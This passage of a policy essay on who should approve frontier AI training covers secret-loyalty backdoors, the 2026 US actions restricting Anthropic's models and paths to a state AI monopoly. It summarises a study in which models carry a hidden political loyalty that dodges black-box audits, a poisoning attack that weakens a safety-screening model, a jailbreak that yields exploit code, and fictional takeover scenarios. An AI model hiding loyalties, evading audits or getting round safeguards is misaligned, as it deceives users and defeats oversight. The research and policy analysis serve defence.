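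Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to have different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. They also want several people to review the code, and several places to store a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that others can check whether anyone has altered the model. They concede that a leader trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, but expect them to be harder to remove if they require few resources and benefit other powerful people.

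### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Researchers have begun to test whether audits would detect a hidden loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained three small open models to encourage users to act on extreme views that would benefit one politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations where users expressed such views. It appeared in no more than 2.5% of conversations where the user's views didn't qualify, and in no more than 1% of those about other politicians.

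The researchers then audited the models only by talking to them. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist found nothing with any of five techniques. They still found nothing when they also knew what triggered it, and an automated auditing system could not reliably distinguish the altered models from unaltered ones. When auditors knew whom the models were loyal to, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of responses.

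That rate amounts to three to five revealing answers in 30 attempts, while unaltered models gave none, so an auditor with the right name could have caught these models by persisting. An approving body could list likely principals, such as the developer's executives and senior politicians, and test for each one. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, also see this as an advantage for defenders, because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. But the method did much worse when the loyal examples made up a small part of the training data. Direct questioning of three models trained that way produced at most one revealing answer in 30, even with the principal's name.

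Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how suspicious samples of the data looked, and it identified loyal examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it made more mistakes as they became rarer. The experiments used a fairly crude loyalty and models much smaller than those at the frontier, so the successes and failures may not carry over to larger models or subtler loyalties. Auditors may also do better if they can look inside a model. In earlier work that Lamerton and Roger cite, researchers recovered a model's hidden objective by examining its internal workings, while asking the model failed.

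Forethought's coup report recommends giving auditors this deeper access, along with the training code and a history of who changed it. A company's leaders might resist, and an insider could tamper with the checks. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which a few dozen doctored training examples planted a hidden weakness in a model that screens for harmful content. The damage was slight enough to escape testing. An insider who can alter the training data may therefore be able to alter the model that inspects it. Auditors would need their own monitoring model and a copy of the data that the insider could not have edited.

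## What happened when the US government controlled access to frontier models in 2026?

The United States has no body that approves successor training, so most of the evidence on capture and insiders comes from other industries and from companies' own reviews. But for 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use two of the world's most capable AI models, both made by Anthropic. No statute gave it a general power to approve AI models, and the president had just signed an order disclaiming any such power. Officials controlled access to finished models rather than their training, but they still had to decide whom to trust, what to demand and how much to explain.

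### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government was already fighting Anthropic in court by then. The company held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". When talks failed, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.

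On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth also designated the company under a separate military procurement statute. Anthropic challenged the first designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and the second in a federal district court in California.

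The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the statutes differ. The procurement statute applies only to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith doesn't fit that description. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

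The 2018 Act is broader and applies if anyone might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, extract data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent in a list like this, and Hegseth had not found any. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority considered this manipulation whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, since Claude had already refused tasks from government users. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor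 would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The Pentagon's worry is understandable, because soldiers need to know whether their software will work. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, a secretary could probably designate any of these developers a supply chain risk, and would be free to choose which. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government kept using Claude after calling it a risk, but the majority did not find this persuasive.

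The litigation was also slow by the standards of AI development. Although the D.C. Circuit expedited the case, 200 days passed between Anthropic's petition and the judgment. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The designation never stopped Anthropic from training models. If an official had blocked a training run instead, a 200-day case would have delayed the developer slightly longer than the six months in the illustrative model, even if the developer won.

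### A voluntary review in early June

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

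The order also expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). A developer that read the order on 2 June could reasonably have concluded that it could release a model without the government's permission.

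### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

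At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no specific details of the national security concern, and officials gave their evidence only verbally.

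The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. They had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said the technique gave users of Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos.

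Anthropic disputed this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could produce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government hasn't published any of its own.

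Officials did have reasons for caution. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse such models. A bypass that works on a few tasks might lead to one that works on many, and the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argues that Anthropic had brought the government's intervention on itself by describing its product as a weapon.

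Anthropic objected mainly to the standard the order implied, that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall. It doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it believes this standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to see why this jailbreak required such a broad order, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous flaw.

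### Export law and private letters

The government has not published the order or its legal basis. The most likely authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under that Act, the Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular activity needs a licence. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to American companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China.

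Giving a foreign national inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", which explains how an export rule could apply to Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Earlier letters typically concerned particular customers, whereas this order covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

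The order also doesn't clearly fit the power that Just Security describes, which covers activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The known complaint about Fable 5 was about software vulnerabilities. The department may have relied on a different provision, but outsiders can't check while the letter stays secret.

The Act limits court challenges to such a letter. It exempts most decisions under the Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency's decision as arbitrary. It also exempts them from the usual requirement to give public notice of new rules and invite comments. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave them.

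The second argument is hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered it in a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a Commerce Department trade blacklist, and found the company unlikely to succeed. Anthropic could have tried a constitutional claim like the one it won in California, but that case took more than five months. So Anthropic would have had a strong reason to negotiate even if it had been confident of winning.

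### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

Anthropic's executives spent two weeks negotiating with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that, according to people familiar with the talks, chief executive Amodei stayed largely out of them, which helped reduce friction. If those people are right, access to a frontier model depended partly on how well the company's chief executive got on with the officials in charge.

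In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. About 200 firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had used Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in the month. The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, so the public still had no access to that version, although it had more safeguards than the one restored to selected organisations. This makes sense if the aim was to help defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them, but the government published no criteria that would show an excluded company why it had been left out.

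Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Lutnick's letter attached conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments.

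Anthropic published its own, more detailed commitments the same day. It promised to give designated government partners early access to new models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, to provide dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and to work with the government and other companies toward a shared voluntary standard.

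Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the ban did not produce all of these commitments. The reported conditions also concerned security, and none required Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, which counts against the suspicion that officials used the directive to win the Pentagon dispute. Even so, the threat of another ban makes review less voluntary. Under the June order, Anthropic could decline to offer its next model for review, but after 30 June it would have to consider that the government might treat declining as a breach and ban the models it was already selling. Less than a month after the president disclaimed any authority to require preclearance, Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

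### Who chose OpenAI's customers?

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would offer a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government, before releasing the model more widely in the following weeks. The administration had requested this but had not ordered it. It may not have needed a formal order, since OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials need to know about a model's dangers and safeguards to test it, but choosing its users also gives them influence over which businesses get the best tools first. Some of those businesses may develop AI themselves. If the government approved one developer and left out its rival, the approved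 developer could use the model in its research and get a head start on its own next model.

There is still a reasonable case for giving the government some say in who gets early access. A company choosing alone may favour its largest customers, while officials may know that a water utility or a bank's payment system is at particular risk. Under published criteria, the government could recommend such organisations without approving every early user.

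The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But Anthropic had to withdraw models already on the market under a legal order, while OpenAI negotiated over one it hadn't yet released. Several of Trump's technology advisers had publicly attacked Anthropic, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had accused it of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who opposes early AI standards, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The government didn't publish its reasons, so it is very hard to tell how much of the difference between the two cases came from the models and how much from politics.

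Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to establish a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and treats all frontier developers equally. Publishing a jailbreak while it still works would help attackers, but officials could give the company the evidence in confidence and publish an explanation once the flaw is fixed.

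Clear rules would also need a way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. The scale would give officials a more specific basis for judgment than general alarm. But the companies writing it have a direct interest in the results, so a government that adopted it without independent testing would expose itself to the kind of influence that capture theory predicts.

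### Could the same methods control training?

The June directive, like other controls on release, didn't prevent in-house work on successor models. Anthropic continued to train new models, and the unreleased models that METR studied finished training in the following months.

The June order did affect some internal use, however, because its ban on access by foreign employees prevented part of Anthropic's staff from using the company's newest released models, even for research. If the government applied a similar order to a model still in development, foreign researchers might be unable to train it, test it or use it to build a successor. At a company with many such researchers, this could seriously delay a training run even if no official refused to approve it. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought even the June order would lead Chinese-born researchers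 at American companies to return to China.

It is uncertain whether export law would support such an order, and the president has other powers that might apply more directly to training. The June case still shows how officials might use those powers. All customers lost access to two leading models because of a private letter, and the company had to bargain with the department that sent it to restore access. If officials approved training the same way, a developer might not learn why its run had been blocked, and its rivals might not learn what it had promised in order to proceed. The case lasted less than three weeks and involved one company, so it can't show whether officials would use such power fairly over several years.

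### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the administration was emphasising self-regulation again. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and attempts to gain unintended access to computer systems;
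- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Unlike the June directive, the Accord explicitly covers training, but it is voluntary and gives nobody outside the company the power to refuse a training run. It suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Accord could still be useful if the auditors find problems that the companies would have missed or hidden, though this depends on how much the auditors are allowed to see.

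On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

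The group has no known authority to approve models, but its recommendations could determine who gets that authority, so its membership matters. After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "the hammer of justice has smashed" Anthropic's arguments. He may well be able to separate a contract dispute from general policy, but Anthropic would have reason to doubt that if the Force recommended giving the Pentagon a say over frontier models.

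As of December 2026, the Accord remains voluntary and the Force does not appear to have published its recommendations, which are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation. In October, Clayton said that incident reporting by companies was a central priority and that the Force was considering making it mandatory. According to MeriTalk (2026), he cited a case in which Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. If the Force recommends nothing stronger than a reporting duty, the government could probably still respond to the next emergency with a private letter from the Commerce Department.

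## How could executive control become a state monopoly?

In June 2026 the US government gave up control of two Anthropic models after 18 days. A future administration might keep such control and use it to favour one developer. State monopolisation is a government's use of its legal powers to make itself, or one project it controls, the only permitted developer of the most advanced AI. A president could attempt this with one dramatic seizure, but it could also happen gradually:

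1. **Voluntary testing.** The government asks developers to let it examine new models.
2. **Mandatory permission.** Developers may not train or release a frontier model until officials agree.
3. **Selective permission.** Officials approve some developers quickly and keep others waiting.
4. **A favoured project.** One developer gets government money, chips and secret information, and accepts government control in return.
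5. **Exclusion.** Officials refuse permission to everyone else, or merge the other developers into the favoured project.

Each step could seem reasonable to people who had accepted the one before. For example, if officials already judge which training runs are safe, helping the developer with the best safety record may seem natural. But US law makes it much easier for a president to arrange testing and build up a favoured project than to require developers to get permission or to exclude them.

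### Compulsory tests and permission

A president can make some reporting compulsory without a new law. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden required companies training large models to share their safety test results with the government. The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

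Requiring permission is harder because, under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that an agency would need new legislation to license frontier models. They think emergency law might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but a licensing system is meant to prevent an emergency long before it happens.

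The most obvious emergency law to use is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. A president who declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. That might cover a developer's foreign investors or its contracts for overseas data centres. But if an American company trains a model on its own chips in Texas, there may be no foreign party involved. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

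### Favouring some developers over others

If Congress created a permit, the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit favouritism. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing scheme that restrains speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government has to justify a refusal. An official bound by these conditions could not leave a disfavoured company's application undecided indefinitely.

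Courts have not settled whether building an AI model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules that required a licence to export his encryption program, Snuffle. Courts treated its source code as speech because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. An appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only a machine reads. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms like source code and model weights like object code. However, Bernstein's case isn't binding precedent, and a court might decide that safety tests regulate what a model does rather than what it expresses. If so, the government might not have to provide the safeguards.

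Even if a court applied its strictest standard, the government could win on national security grounds. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher infer that officials could justify restrictions on AI by pointing to future harm, most easily for models that help people make biological weapons. Free-speech law therefore seems more likely to make licensing fair and prompt than to prevent it.

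### Building up one project

The government can already choose a contractor, pay it and give it classified data. The Defense Production Act lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other orders. A president could probably use the Act to put one AI project first in line for chips.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to go further and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether such an order is legal depends on what the government demands, and that ambiguities in the Act help both sides. An order to deliver a product Anthropic already sells would look more like an ordinary use of the Act than an order to retrain Claude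 without its restrictions would. Lawfare reports that the administration apparently dropped the threat that Friday and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead, so no court had to rule on the question. Congress can also limit these powers, because most of them expire unless it renews them every few years.

Secrecy would help a favoured project too. The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls, which includes much of the work contractors do for it. The chosen developer could then use results that its rivals were not allowed to see, and outsiders would find its work harder to check.

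Imposing secrecy on developers outside the project would be much harder. Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government shows that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. But in 1979 it persuaded a district court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter revealing similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

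Mark and Scher doubted in September 2025 that speculative dangers from AI would meet this standard, because nobody had yet seen AI cause great destruction. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which gives the government better evidence. But a judge would probably still want to know how a particular research paper could lead to a catastrophe.

### Excluding everyone else

The best-known limit on presidential seizures comes from a 1952 Supreme Court case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to do this. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had earlier decided against letting presidents use seizure to settle labour disputes. In a concurring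 opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

The DPA then included a power to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. That power expired in 1953. A president who seized an AI company's data centres without new authority from Congress would probably lose in court, although the case might take longer than the 55 days between Truman's order and the ruling.

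Congress could authorise a seizure, but the government would then owe the owners compensation, so refusing permits would be cheaper. A company refused a permit keeps its chips and buildings and loses only the right to use them for frontier training, so a court is less likely to treat the refusal as a taking of property. A licensing law as open-ended as the Sanders–Casar bill would allow an administration to exclude every private developer without seizing anything.

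### Can the approving body be independent of the president?

Congress has often tried to shield regulation from presidential politics by creating commissions whose members a president could dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

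On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC members' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional, and it overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people exercising it for him. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to apply to most commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue in the government's name. A federal commission that licensed AI developers would almost certainly do some of these things, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

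On the same day, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), the vote was 5–4, and Roberts tied the exception to the Founders' belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference. An AI commission has no such history. The majority relied more on tradition than on the size of the danger, so it may not be enough to argue that control over frontier AI is just as dangerous in partisan hands as control over money.

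The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how a president can put pressure on a body that licenses a dangerous technology. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its five members and a former chairman. NPR, which saw the dismissal email, reported that it gave no reason (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson called the dismissal contrary to law and precedent. He was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC's creation in 1975, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Trump had recently signed an order that criticised the commission for approving too few reactors, so the pressure was to grant more permits. But a president could use the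 same power to dismiss officials for being too generous to a disfavoured company.

Congress still has some ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote like the one in Hastings-Woodhouse's design. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees.

These rules would protect against reckless approvals better than against exclusion. If a commission of five needed four votes to approve a training run, a president who dismissed two members would leave only three, and the commission couldn't approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This would hinder a president who wanted a dangerous run to proceed, but one who wanted to stop private developers could do so by leaving the seats empty. That would be especially useful if a government project didn't need the commission's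 permission, because it could continue while its competitors waited.

### The case for a single government project

Some people have proposed a state monopoly, in the form of a single government project, as the safer choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to decide the balance of military power and thought AI companies' security was far too weak to keep it from Chinese spies. He expected the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) He wanted a proper chain of command over the technology, and a secure lead over China to give researchers time to make superintelligence safe.

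In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. It chiefly recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It also wanted AI-related goods to get the highest priority rating under the DPA. Congress has not created the programme.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea in more detail and tentatively rejects it, based on three comparisons.

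A single project would have no Western competitor, so its leaders would be under less pressure to race and could take more time over safety. Pooling the West's chips might also extend its lead over China, which would make it easier to pause. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or by trying to delay American development, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically hard to slow down. If there were several companies instead, regulation could reduce racing between them, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies have a reason to expose flaws in one another's models.

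A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract stronger attacks earlier. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought thinks its model weights would be harder to steal, but isn't sure China would be less likely to steal them.

Concentration of power is the deciding consideration for Forethought. If there were only one project, no rival would have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty or the incentive to expose it. Companies also sell their best models partly because competitors do, so a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. And because there is only one president, a single project would probably work more closely with the White House than any of several companies would. Forethought's separate research note *AGI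 and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if its abilities grew fast enough.

Careful design could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project to lobby or invest in news media. However, Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such rules once it had enormous power. A monopoly would not lose customers to competitors if it withheld its models, and its charter would restrain it only if some institution could still enforce it.

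Forethought calls its conclusion very uncertain, and there are good arguments against it. Each additional project increases the chance that somebody builds a dangerous model. The bureaucracy that Forethought counts as a drawback might be an advantage if AI is improving faster than researchers can make it safe. The analysis also depends heavily on how well regulation would work with several projects, which was mostly speculation in December 2024. Since then, California and New York have passed laws and several developers have paused training, but no American regulator can yet stop a dangerous run, which makes the case for several projects look weaker.

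### A committee of officials and executives

A monopoly might belong to the state and a company together. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from April 2025, describes how this could happen. In it, a company called OpenBrain leads American AI development. After a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against the company, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and creates an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. In the less disastrous of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

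The slowdown costs OpenBrain its lead over China. To restore it, the president uses the DPA to shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%. The other companies' leaders agree in exchange for concessions, including a place in the project. The committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets the AI's goals, and each can read every other member's conversations with the AI.

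These rules protect committee members from one another much better than they protect anyone else. No member can secretly ask the AI for help in a plot, but people outside the committee have no vote. Still, before an election, the members agree to give both major parties equal access to the AI's advice, partly out of idealism and partly because they fear a whistleblower and a backlash from Congress, the courts and the public.

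The AI Futures Project calls this ending a "takeover" by the committee and explicitly doesn't recommend it. The outcome is good largely because the members choose to use their power well. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that officials would act this way, and its use of the DPA goes well beyond anything courts have approved. It also assumed one dominant company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project scenario, gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several companies were contending for the lead by early 2026. Close competition would leave the government without an obvious favourite and give the excluded companies more to lose.

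### Are officials more answerable than executives?

Supporters of government control can reply that somebody will hold this power anyway, and that an elected government is a better choice than a company. Voters can remove a president. Courts can strike down a decision that an official had no legal authority to make, whereas a chief executive can usually do anything the law doesn't forbid. Executives answer to boards and investors, but OpenAI's board fired Altman and had to take him back within a week, and most of the people affected by AI own no shares in the company.

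Presidential control over regulators can also make it clearer who is responsible. In *Slaughter*, Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If an independent board approves a disastrous training run, voters may not know whom to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Republicans welcomed the ruling for making government more accountable to voters, while Democrats and some former officials feared it would politicise regulation, including that of nuclear energy.

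This is a strong argument against leaving approval power with executives, but it does not require a state monopoly. A government can regulate several private developers and still answer to voters for how it regulates them. If the government owns the only project, the people judging the safety of training work for the same president as the people who want the results.

Elections are also slow. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in a four-year presidential term. Voters might not learn about a bad decision until it had shaped several generations of models, and if the project was classified, they might never learn about it. A government with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to win the next election, which is why the fictional committee had to decide who could get campaign advice.

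### What would have to fail?

A lasting monopoly would probably need help from Congress, either through a licensing law with few limits or through years of funding for one project. If Congress did nothing, a president could still improvise with export controls, contracts and the Defense Production Act, but each leaves gaps. The Senate would also have to confirm compliant officials, or tolerate empty seats and temporary appointments.

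Courts would have to accept the arrangement or act too late. Judges can probably move quickly against an open seizure, as they did in *Youngstown*, but a series of permit delays is harder to challenge because each might have a plausible safety reason, and a judge would have to decide whether it was genuine. Employees would have to keep working, and whistleblowers would have to stay silent or fail to persuade anyone. Other countries could still train frontier models, so an American monopoly would become a world monopoly only if the project got far enough ahead of them.

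The companies could also agree to a monopoly, which might be harder to stop than a seizure. The steel companies stopped Truman by suing to get their mills back. In *AI 2027*, the excluded companies' leaders get a share of the power, so the people best placed to sue have little reason to. Customers, employees and ordinary citizens might object, but they could struggle to show a court the kind of personal harm that would let them sue.

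## What does the US Atomic Energy Commission show about approval power?

Congress has created a state monopoly over a dangerous new technology at least once before. In 1946 it gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of almost everything needed to release nuclear energy, then gradually removed that control over the next 28 years. During that time, the commission licensed reactors, decided who could see nuclear secrets, and both promoted the nuclear industry and judged its safety.

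### What the commission owned

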